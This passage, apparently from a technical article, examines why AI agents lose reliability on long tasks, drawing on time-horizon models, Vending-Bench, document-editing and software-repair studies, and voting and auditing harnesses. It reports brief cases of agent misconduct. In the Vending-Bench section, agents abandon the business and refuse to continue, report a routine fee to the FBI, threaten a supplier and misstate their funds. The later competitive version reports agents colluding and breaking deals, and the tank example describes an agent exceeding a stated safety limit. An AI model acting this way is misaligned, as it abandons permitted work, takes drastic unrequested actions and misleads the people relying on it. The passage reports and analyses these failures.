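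Under this model, the 80% time horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged this close enough given the noise in the data. He found that his curve, with one adjustable number, fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, which has two.

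A constant failure rate fit people's results less well. About half of them succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, which would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but more than 20% succeeded. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures. He also pointed out that the curve pools people of different ability, which alone could make success fall more slowly on long tasks.

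### Why the 80% horizon is shorter than predicted

Later models have departed further from Ord's prediction. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. That 50% horizon is very uncertain, although the larger set of tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reduced its upper bound from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But Claude Opus 4.6 had a similarly low ratio on the larger set, with horizons of about 70 minutes and 12 hours.

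A low ratio means that success declines gradually. The agent fails more short tasks, and completes more long ones, than a constant failure rate would allow. Hamilton (2026) therefore fitted METR's data with a curve in which the failure rate can change. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

0.5^((*t* / *h*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's model. When *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as tasks get longer, and the ratio of the two horizons becomes 0.322^(1/*k*). Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord abandoned the constant rate because of this finding. A *k* of 0.6, which Ord calls typical of AI agents, implies a ratio of 0.15. He was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5's *k* was no lower than other models', since a lower value would have explained its ratio. For people, *k* was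 about 0.37.

Hamilton takes the falling failure rate to mean that agents which survive the early part of a task become less likely to fail. A mix of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve even if agents never became more reliable. For example, an agent might always fail 16% of the tasks at every length because it lacks a fact they require, and fail the other 84% at a constant rate, with a half-life of 6 hours 26 minutes. It would complete 95% of the 27-minute tasks it has the knowledge for, or 80% of all tasks of that length. At 4 hours 49 minutes, it would complete 60% of the tasks it has the knowledge for, or 50% of the total. These two lengths are Claude Opus 4.5's 80% and 50% horizons. Supplying the missing facts would raise the 50% horizon by only a third, to 6 hours 26 minutes, but would raise the 80% horizon from 27 minutes to about two hours.

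A real agent would not fail 16% of one-minute tasks, so the actual mix must be more gradual, but METR's tasks do differ greatly in difficulty. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks near its 50% horizon and always failed on others. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it puts the 80% horizon at 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty but at 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random, because the unusually hard ones pull the success rate down. In the comments, METR researchers agreed that this effect exists but thought the reanalysis had exaggerated it. One of them had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's published ones,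 rather than far shorter.

Some of the discrepancy comes from how METR fits its curve, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. METR's curve has the form

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

where *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve assumes that agents almost never fail very short tasks. When an agent does fail a few of them, the fit compensates with a lower *β*, which shortens the 80% horizon and lengthens the 50% one. METR tested this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

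Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. If a two-hour task is labeled as 40 minutes, an agent that fails it appears to have failed a short task. The next table shows METR's rough corrections for Claude Opus 4.6 and the ratios they imply.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
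|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Corrected for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.17 |
| Same, using only unpublished tasks | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min | 0.19 |
| Corrected, and allowing a 0.5% failure rate on the easiest tasks | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min | 0.20 |

METR warns that these corrections are very uncertain. They roughly double the ratio but leave it well below 0.32, and differences in difficulty between tasks could explain the remaining gap.

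Hamilton's falling failure rate can be consistent with Sinha and colleagues' finding that errors become more frequent as a run goes on. Sinha and colleagues observed each step of a run, whereas the METR data behind Hamilton's curve record only whether the agent passed or failed the whole task. His curve therefore compares short tasks with long ones, not the early and late parts of the same run. An agent could make more and more mistakes during every task and still produce this curve, provided the tasks differ enough in difficulty. To measure how reliability changes during a run, researchers would need to record when an agent first goes wrong on tasks of similar difficulty.

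## Keeping goals, constraints and facts straight over a long record

The tank agent read the 1.8-metre limit at the start of its run but later let the water rise to 1.87 metres. It could have lost track of the limit in several ways, and each would look different in the run log.

### What losing track looks like in a log

The harness may have cut the limit from the text that the model reads. The simplest way to fit a long record into a context window is to drop the oldest messages, which usually include the instructions. The complete log will still contain the limit, so an investigator has to check what the harness sent to the model at each turn. If the limit disappears from that text at turn 180, and the agent respects it before then but not afterwards, the cut is fairly clearly the cause.

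Many harnesses replace old messages with a summary instead. *LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness for coding agents that does this in stages. When the context window is 40% full, the harness reduces files that the agent has not used lately to outlines. At 60%, the model summarises the older turns, but the first two and the last three stay word for word. At 95%, the harness keeps only the last two turns and the current state of the project. An instruction in the first turn therefore keeps its exact wording at 60% but can be lost at 95%, while a constraint that the user adds in turn 10 may depend on the summary from 60% onwards. In the tank agent's log, an investigator might find the summary "four controllers tested, choose the most accurate", which is correct but omits the limit.

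Sometimes the agent ignores the limit even though it is still in the text. The investigator would then find it in the input for the turn in which the agent chose its controller. A larger context window would not help this agent, but a reminder close to the decision might.

An agent can also lose track of the world even when its record is complete. For example, it might order a valve to close, never read the valve's position, and then reason as if the valve were shut. Its log would then contain a claim about the plant that no measurement supports. Many of the failures in an early test of long-run coherence began with unchecked assumptions like this.

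### A vending machine and a missed delivery

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It had to find wholesalers, order goods by email, tell a second agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. None of these jobs is difficult. The harness showed the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, so the agent relied on notes it could keep in a scratchpad and two databases for anything older.

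A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and most runs used about 25 million tokens. The agent's history was much shorter than that, because the total counts recent text again each time the model rereads it. For example, reading 30,000 tokens a thousand times would count as 30 million.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218 over five runs. A person who played once, for five hours, finished with $844. But in its worst run Sonnet sold nothing and ended with $476, and every model failed badly in some runs.

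The failures usually began in the same way. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed that the goods had arrived. They came later in the day. The second agent reported that it had nothing to stock, and the first agent then went off on a tangent:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to go on.
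- o3-mini began typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and did so for about 1,300 messages.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action, first at 30 days' notice and eventually at one second's.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half of its starting money.

Few agents recovered. One running Gemini 2.0 Flash did so after noticing the date on an old email, and it then made some sales.

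Gaps in knowledge and coherence both contributed to these failures. One line about delivery times would have prevented the first mistake, so a supply test might well have shown a large benefit from knowledge. But an agent that made that mistake and checked its stock again that evening would have lost almost nothing. The runs failed because the agents kept building on an assumption they could easily have tested. Self-conditioning may also have made the later messages worse.

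### Did the failures come from a full memory?

Backlund and Petersson compared the day on which each model's 30,000-token memory filled up with the day on which it stopped selling. These are averages over the runs:

| Model | Day memory filled | Day sales stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
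| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.17, which the researchers take as evidence that growing input alone did not cause the failures. But nine averages are too few to settle the matter, and removing Gemini 2.0 Pro raises the correlation to about 0.81. Even the higher correlation does not show that full memories caused the failures, because an agent that sends few messages per simulated day tends to reach both events later.

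Once the memory is full, the model's input stops growing, but each new message pushes out an old one. Sonnet's 51 further days of sales are therefore evidence against a growing input as the cause of its failure, though the agent could still have failed because it lost something it needed.

In a separate experiment that is more informative on that point, the researchers ran GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger memories did worse. If lost messages had been the main problem, more memory should have helped. The experiment used one weak model with five runs per setting, and the results varied widely, but they are consistent with the logs, in which agents made mistakes about recent deliveries rather than old instructions.

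These models are long out of date. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor, in which an agent runs the business for a simulated year and faces new difficulties such as adversarial suppliers. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had beaten GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on it. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported results from a version in which three agents ran competing machines. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Because the agents competed for customers, this figure is not comparable with those for agents that run a machine alone.

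The $11,182 average suggests that agents' businesses no longer collapse in the first weeks as often as they did in 2025. Still, an average can hide a bad run, and *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark of the same kind, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. It may have lost track of the proposal, or broken the deal on purpose because that was profitable.

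### Damage that builds up in the work itself

A document that an agent edits many times is also a record, and the agent can damage it without forgetting anything. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this damage in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* using DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that covers 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

The Microsoft Research team used edits that a second instruction can undo. In one accounting task, the model splits a ledger into separate files by expense type, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. A program written for each field compares the result with the original and scores it from 0 to 100. It ignores harmless changes, such as writing 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms, but penalises a change from 200 grams of butter to 800. Ten such round trips make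 20 interactions.

The table shows the scores of six of the 19 models. The last column shows the share of runs in which the document lost at least 10 points in a single round trip.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
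| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |

The three best models lost 25 points on average, which the researchers describe as corrupting a quarter of the content. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short test would not have shown the difference.

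Average scores fell smoothly, but a typical document came through several round trips almost intact and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one. These sudden drops account for more than 80% of the total damage in every model. Better models made about as many small errors as weaker ones, but their large errors came later and less often. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, which a user is less likely to notice.

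The drops did not come at a constant rate. GPT-5.4 badly damaged 13.9% of documents in the first round trip. At that rate, 78% would have suffered a sudden drop after ten round trips, but only 55% did. As with METR's tasks, a mix of easy and hard cases could explain this. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a score of 98, the researchers' threshold for being ready, in only 11 of the 52 fields.

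Giving the models tools made the results worse. With a basic harness that let them read files, write files and run code, four GPT models lost a further 6 points on average, and GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The models read two to five times as much text as they did without tools, and they wrote out files directly more often than they edited them with code. Laban and colleagues say they did not optimise the harness, so a better one might reverse the result.

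GPT-5.4 also did worse when there was more text. It finished at 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and at 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Its score on the main test rose from 71.5 to 77.8 when the researchers removed the irrelevant files they had placed alongside the documents.

Each edit was a new session in which the model saw the current document and one instruction, which together filled a small part of its context window. It had no copy of the original, so it took any earlier damage as correct. The damage did not come from forgetting a conversation, so better summaries of the agent's history would not have helped.

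It is less clear whether the large errors were slips or came from a lack of knowledge. Models did best in Python, which is plentiful in their training data, and worse in niche formats such as music notation. This suggests that knowledge of the format matters. Researchers could test this by giving the model a manual for each format and repeating the edits.

Newer models did much better. The final score rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, and the versions tested came out 16 months apart. But when the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60 and was still declining at the end.

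### Coding agents that reach the right code and lose it

In software repair, researchers can see more closely when an agent loses good work, because they can compare every edit with a known solution. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 16,758 runs by seven models in three harnesses. The paper comes from Amazon's AWS AI Labs and Monash University, and Columbia University's DAPLab also presents the project in its own *Coherence Collapse*.

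The researchers first checked whether each failed agent had opened the right files, read the right functions and edited them. In two of the three harnesses, the five stronger models had edited the right functions in 60% to 69% of their failures on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, so finding the fault was not the main difficulty.

They then sorted 914 of these failures by what happened to the edits. In 39.7% of them, the agent reached the right code and then abandoned or broke its own work, which the researchers call coherence collapse. In most of these runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of its edits survived in the final version. In the other 97, the agent made an edit that resembled the correct repair and later overwrote or damaged it. In five runs, the agent at one point produced exactly the reference solution, and all five of those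 intermediate versions passed the tests when the researchers submitted them.

These five agents knew enough to write the repair and carried it out correctly, but they lacked a reason to stop. They may not have recognised that the repair was right, in which case they needed better checking more than a better memory.

For the larger group, the label is harder to justify. An agent that does not understand a fault may also try one repair after another and discard them all. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they distinguish coherence collapse from plain logic errors by how much an edit overlaps with the reference solution, not by evidence of the cause. Two annotators agreed well on the labels (kappa 0.80 for the three main classes), but they were applying the same rule. The strongest cases are the 30 runs, about 3% of the 914, that reproduced the reference solution exactly or almost exactly.

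Coherence collapse rose from 21.7% of failures among the shortest quarter of runs to 63.7% among the longest. Almost all of this rise came from agents that kept discarding their edits, and repeated repair attempts themselves make a run longer. Agents that had nearly solved the problem were no more likely to spoil their work in long runs than in short ones, so a crowded context window does not seem to explain those failures.

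### Long histories on the web and in code

Researchers can measure the effect of a long history directly by adding irrelevant material to the record. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split each of 56 web tasks that Claude models had completed before into two halves. The second half left out a detail that the agent had to recall from the first, such as which airport to search near. The researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks between the halves until the history reached between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens.

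*Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that success rates fell steeply, but more for some models than others. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 had dropped from 44.4% to 2.7%, while o4-mini, a reasoning model, had dropped from 46.2% to 21.2%.

Many agents carried on with the last inserted task. One was supposed to find a park map on the Six Flags website but kept looking for restaurants on Yelp. Others returned to the right website but failed there, which happened in 43% of Llama 4's runs, 37% of o4-mini's, 27% of Claude 3.7's and 21% of GPT-4.1's. One agent that had to find cruises from Miami to the Bahamas returned to the correct cruise company's website but left the route out of its search.

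The facts were still in the text these models read, so the harness had not cut them. When the researchers had the agent summarize the relevant history before each step, results improved somewhat for three of the four models. In a few runs, the agent wrote a summary with the right information and still continued with the wrong task. These runs are the clearest examples of a detail that is still in the text but no longer affects what the agent does.

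The fall probably had causes besides length. The researchers also left the browser on the last page of the last inserted task, so the agent had to navigate back as well as remember. The kinds of error showed no clear trend as the history grew from 25,000 tokens upwards. *LOCA-bench* (2026) uses a cleaner design, in which the task stays the same and only the amount of material in its environment grows.

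Qiu and colleagues reported "remarkable long-context robustness" in coding agents on projects of 10,000 to one million tokens, which appears to contradict Chung and colleagues' result. Those token counts measure the size of the project rather than the history that the model reads. In 90% of the evaluations, the agent began with only an introductory file and a list of file names. It searched for what it needed in sessions that averaged 10 to 22 turns, while the harness compressed the rest. The agent could therefore avoid most of the irrelevant text, which Chung and colleagues had placed directly in the model's context. The two results are compatible if agents cope well with a large store of information when little of it enters the context window at once.

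### Incoherence as inconsistency between runs

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherent" in a statistical sense. They ask whether a model that fails a task repeatedly fails in the same way each time. To measure this, they run the model on the same task many times and divide its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it lies between 0 and 1.

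Suppose the correct flow through the tank's valve is 10 litres per minute and three agents each estimate it twice.

| Estimates | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 and 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 and 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

For coding tasks, Hägele and colleagues score each software test as 1 if the agent's program passes and 0 if it fails. If an agent passes a test in a fraction *q* of its runs, the squared bias is (1 − *q*)² and the variance is *q*(1 − *q*). These add up to 1 − *q*, so the error-incoherence, which is the variance's share of that total, is *q*. A test the agent never passes contributes only bias, while one it passes nine times out of ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9. An agent can become more accurate and more incoherent at the same time, because its remaining failures are on tests it usually passes.

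The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repair and safety questions, usually with at least 30 samples per question. Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so they also compared runs on the same question or repair task. Runs with above-median reasoning length or number of actions had clearly higher error-incoherence than shorter runs, despite similar accuracy. This rules out differences in difficulty between tasks as the explanation, but a bad start could still cause both a long run and an erratic result.

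Incoherence did not change consistently with model size. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, error fell with size on all groups of general-knowledge questions. Error-incoherence also fell on easy questions, but it stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as noisy. They also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias shrank faster than variance. The researchers infer that the models learned the goal before they learned to follow it through a long sequence of steps.

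Error-incoherence is a poor way to separate knowledge from coherence without reading the logs. An agent that lacks a fact should often fail in the same way every time, while slips should scatter its results, but missing knowledge can also scatter results and slips can also repeat. For example, an agent that does not know what kind of valve the tank has may guess differently in each run, and its ignorance will then appear as variance.

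A lost constraint can also appear as bias. If the harness always removes the 1.8-metre limit from the agent's context at turn 180, and the agent then always chooses the same unsafe controller, error-incoherence is 0 because the outcome never varies, even though the agent contradicts its instructions in every run. Finding the lost constraint requires comparing the actions in a single run with the instructions given at its start, but error-incoherence only compares outcomes across runs.

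## Noticing and repairing mistakes: checks, votes and the harness

The tank agent that typed a gain of 0.5 instead of 0.05 could still have saved its design by running the final file once more and looking at the water level. The earlier formula for horizon length treats every mistake as fatal, but agents catch and undo some of theirs. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and repairs a share *c* of its errors, then

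chance of a lasting error per step = (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*)

With *p* at 0.99 and *c* at 0.9, the chance of an unrepaired mistake at each step is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The agent does as well as one that gets 99.9% of steps right and never checks, and its 50% horizon rises from about 69 steps to about 693.

| Share of errors repaired | Horizon at 99% accuracy per step | Horizon at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
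| 0% | 69 steps | 693 steps |
| 50% | 138 steps | 1,386 steps |
| 90% | 693 steps | 6,931 steps |
| 99% | 6,931 steps | 69,314 steps |

The horizon depends on the share of errors that go unrepaired. Raising the repair rate from 0% to 50% halves that share and so doubles the horizon, as does raising it from 90% to 95%.

The formula leaves out the extra work of repairs, which depends on how soon the agent finds an error. Suppose the tank job needs 300 correct commands, the agent's checks are perfect, and after a failed check it repeats everything since the previous check. At 99% accuracy per command, an agent that checks after every 10 commands will issue about 332 commands on average. If it checks after every 100, it will issue about 820, and if it checks only at the end, about 6,100. The formula also ignores false alarms, which can lead an agent to replace correct work. Some of the coding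 agents in *Coherence Collapse* wrote the correct repair and then replaced it.

### What makes an error repairable

An agent can repair an error only if the error leaves a visible sign, the agent looks for that sign, and the damage can still be undone. If 95% of errors leave a sign, the agent looks 80% of the time, and it can undo 90% of what it finds, then *c*, the share of errors it repairs, is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.68. The horizon at 99% accuracy is then about 219 steps, well short of 693, even though each of the three shares is at least 80%.

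Clear outside feedback helps agents a great deal. The programming agents in *LongCLI-Bench* passed more than twice as many tasks once they could see their test results. Without such feedback, models judge their own work poorly. Chen and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found that models trying to correct their reasoning without outside information do not reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse.

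Agents must also be able to fix the errors they notice. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 32 scenarios, such as building a board game in five stages, that took an average of 90 tool calls and a million tokens. Whenever an agent met less than 60% of a task's requirements, a language model playing the user listed the ones it had missed and explained why, so the agent only had to fix its errors, not find them. A second round raised GPT-5.2's pass rate from 28.1% to 53.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 28.1% to 37.5%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 9.4%. These percentages match whole numbers out of 32, so GPT-5.2 repaired 8 of its 23 failures and Gemini 3 Pro repaired 3 of its 23. The counts are small and the models are old, but the results suggest that models with the same initial pass rate can differ in how well they use feedback.

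Some damage is permanent. The tank agent can rerun a simulation, but it can't recover the 170 trial runs it used on premature tuning. An agent may also not check for mistakes, as happened in *Vending-Bench* after the missed deliveries.

### A million moves without a mistake

Voting can catch errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that is not trained to reason at length. The accuracy of the reasoning models in the dispute over that puzzle had collapsed at around eight disks.

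MAKER gives each move to a fresh call of the model. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy for the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position. It sees none of the earlier history, so a long record cannot distract it. MAKER repeats each question until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. It discards any reply that breaks the required format or runs past 750 tokens, and asks again.

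The chance that a vote picks the right move has a simple form. Suppose each reply is right with probability *p* and, as a worst case, all wrong replies agree with one another. Take any order of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap every vote. The result is an equally long order in which the wrong answer wins. The winner always finishes exactly *k* votes ahead, so the original order is (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the swapped one. The right answer therefore wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*), and for a task of *s* steps

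task success = (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)^(−*s*)

With *k* = 1, MAKER accepts the first reply, and the formula reduces to *p*^*s*, the earlier result for an agent that never checks. For the 20-disk puzzle it gives:

| Lead required (*k*) | Success at 99% accuracy per reply | Success at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | practically 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.99% |

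At 99% accuracy, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote makes a wrong choice about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. Meyerson and colleagues wanted a 95% chance of success and chose a lead of three votes (*k* = 3), which is enough for any error rate below about 1 in 270.

All this assumes that replies go wrong independently. In a test of that assumption, GPT-4.1 mini answered the same 10,000 random moves twice and got none wrong both times. In the full run, though, a few moves were far harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspect replies helped mainly with moves like these. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, and shorter ones about one time in a thousand. The long replies were too rare to change the average error rate much, but removing them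 and badly formatted replies left fewer moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

### Why voting does not always help

Voting on long answers is nearly useless because the candidates would hardly ever include a correct one. At 99% accuracy per move, a 1,000-move reply is entirely correct about once in 23,000 attempts. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of moves in each reply.

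Splitting the work into small pieces is not enough either. Sinha and colleagues tried a majority vote at every turn of the running-total task, using as much text as step-by-step reasoning would have, but it barely helped Gemma3 12B. They take this as a sign that long execution needs sequential reasoning, which parallel samples cannot replace. Another possible reason is that the samples made the same mistakes. If a model's most common answer is wrong on 5% of steps, extra votes only make that wrong answer more certain to win, and the model will finish fewer than 1% of 100-step jobs without an error. Gemma3 also answered directly, whereas MAKER's calls could write out some reasoning first and did not read a history of earlier answers.

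MAKER also had the large advantage of starting with a known decomposition. The prompt supplied the strategy, and the researchers had defined what a step was. The position of the 20 disks contains all the information the next call needs, and each position has exactly one correct move under the strategy, so a program can count identical answers as votes. Meyerson and colleagues say they set out to isolate execution from what they call insight, meaning the invention of ideas and plans. In the terms used here, they supplied the knowledge and the plan and then repaired coherence, which was enough for a million steps. This is strong evidence that slips on known steps can be corrected, but it is little evidence about jobs in which the agent has to find the steps itself.

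In the tank job, competent engineers might disagree about whether to test the valve or the outlet next, so identical answers would be rare and a vote might never produce a winner. But if the model believes that flow is proportional to the valve's opening, nearly every copy will vote for the wrong valve. Meyerson and colleagues have also begun to let agents vote on how to split up a task, but so far they report only preliminary results, on multiplying large numbers.

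When a program can score finished work, one good attempt is enough, so the system doesn't need a majority vote. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 12 long tasks of this kind, including formal proofs and code for graphics processors. Running more independent agents soon stopped helping. With a 27-billion-parameter model, ten teams of ten collaborating agents beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. At equal cost, the teams beat a frontier model on half of the tasks. Most long jobs have no such scorer, or have one that runs only at the end.

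### A harness that audits its own progress

In *LongHorizon-Harness*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to build checking into the harness for ordinary computer work, where nobody supplies the steps. Their harness divides the work among three roles, and the same model played all three in the main experiments.

A manager keeps a written record of the task. The record lists the requirements, the files produced so far and the facts discovered, with each entry marked as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. The manager cannot see or operate the computer. It picks one unmet requirement and writes a small assignment with its own acceptance criteria. An executor has 30 minutes to carry out the assignment, starting in a fresh context. Afterwards, an auditor inspects the computer with read-only tools. The auditor gets the executor's report but not its reasoning, and has to find its own evidence.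 The manager updates the record only after the audit, and the harness discards the executor's history. A task can take up to 25 rounds.

The researchers compared the harness with more conventional set-ups of the same model:

| Test | Model | Tasks completed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (screen and command line) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% |
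| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop work) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% |

The OSWorld comparisons are the weakest. The agents without the harness could only click and type on the screen, one action at a time, while those with it could also run shell commands, so some of the gain may come from better tools. Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 7 of the 34 tasks without the harness and 12 with it. It completed eight tasks only with the harness and three only without it. On two of those three, adding the harness took its score from full marks to zero.

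WeaveBench offers a fairer comparison, because the agents on both sides ran in Claude Code with the same privileges. But the new harness used 2.3 times as many tokens there, and Ma and colleagues did not give the plain agent the same budget for second attempts. On six of the benchmark's 17 game tasks, the plain agent scored 0.04 or less, and with the harness it scored between 0.30 and 0.92. On the other 11, the average hardly changed, from 0.81 to 0.82. The gain came almost entirely from tasks the plain agent had failed almost completely, and a simple restart might have rescued some of those runs too.

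That objection is weaker on Terminal-Bench, where the harness used 24% fewer tokens and still did better. The gain was smaller, about 20 more successes in 267 runs, and was concentrated in work that leaves lasting evidence, such as installing and configuring software, where success rose from 59% to 89%. Success fell from 79% to 67% in data science and from 92% to 75% in mathematics. These groups have only 12 to 27 runs each, but Ma and colleagues plausibly suggest that success fell because the auditor can confidently confirm a wrong answer when the real test uses a hidden threshold or depends on an unstated convention.

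The paper reports no ablation, in which components are removed one at a time, so we can't tell whether the gain came from the written record, the fresh contexts or the audits. It instead compares pairs of runs with and without the harness. In one pair, the plain agent recognised that a dialog in the network tool Wireshark was not responding, yet returned to it for more than 400 steps. With the harness, the record listed the evidence still missing, and later executors collected it another way. In another pair, the agent had to repair a spreadsheet and document its state before and after. The plain agent changed the spreadsheet before it had finished documenting the errors. With the harness, the record still listed that evidence as required, so the agent collected it first. The Wireshark case looks like a failure to revise a plan and the spreadsheet case like a failure to order the steps, so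 the harness seems to have improved planning as well as coherence.

### Does recovery matter more than making fewer mistakes?

In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues claim that success depends more on whether the loop around the model can notice and recover from failures than on the quality of the model's individual steps. They argue this from the literature and do not measure it. The recovery formula does not support ranking either factor above the other in general, because cutting the error rate tenfold lengthens the horizon as much as cutting the share of errors missed tenfold. It is more useful to compare how easy each cut is to make.

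The survey cites one result that counts against its own claim. In a comparison of how well three models corrected themselves without outside help, GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model answered 94% correctly and fixed only 16.7%. Although GPT-3.5 fixed a larger share of its errors, it would still be wrong on about 25% of questions after these corrections, compared with about 5% for the strongest model, if neither changed any correct answers to wrong ones.

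The comparison gives a reason not to rely on better models alone. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but deeper ones that are harder to find. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a similar pattern on AA-Briefcase, a test built from projects that last several weeks. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources. Claude Fable 5, the best of them, satisfied every criterion on 3% of tasks. If a new model raises *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 but its subtler errors lower *c* from 0.9 to 0.5, the horizon only doubles, from 693 steps to 1,386. It would grow tenfold if *c* stayed at 0.9.

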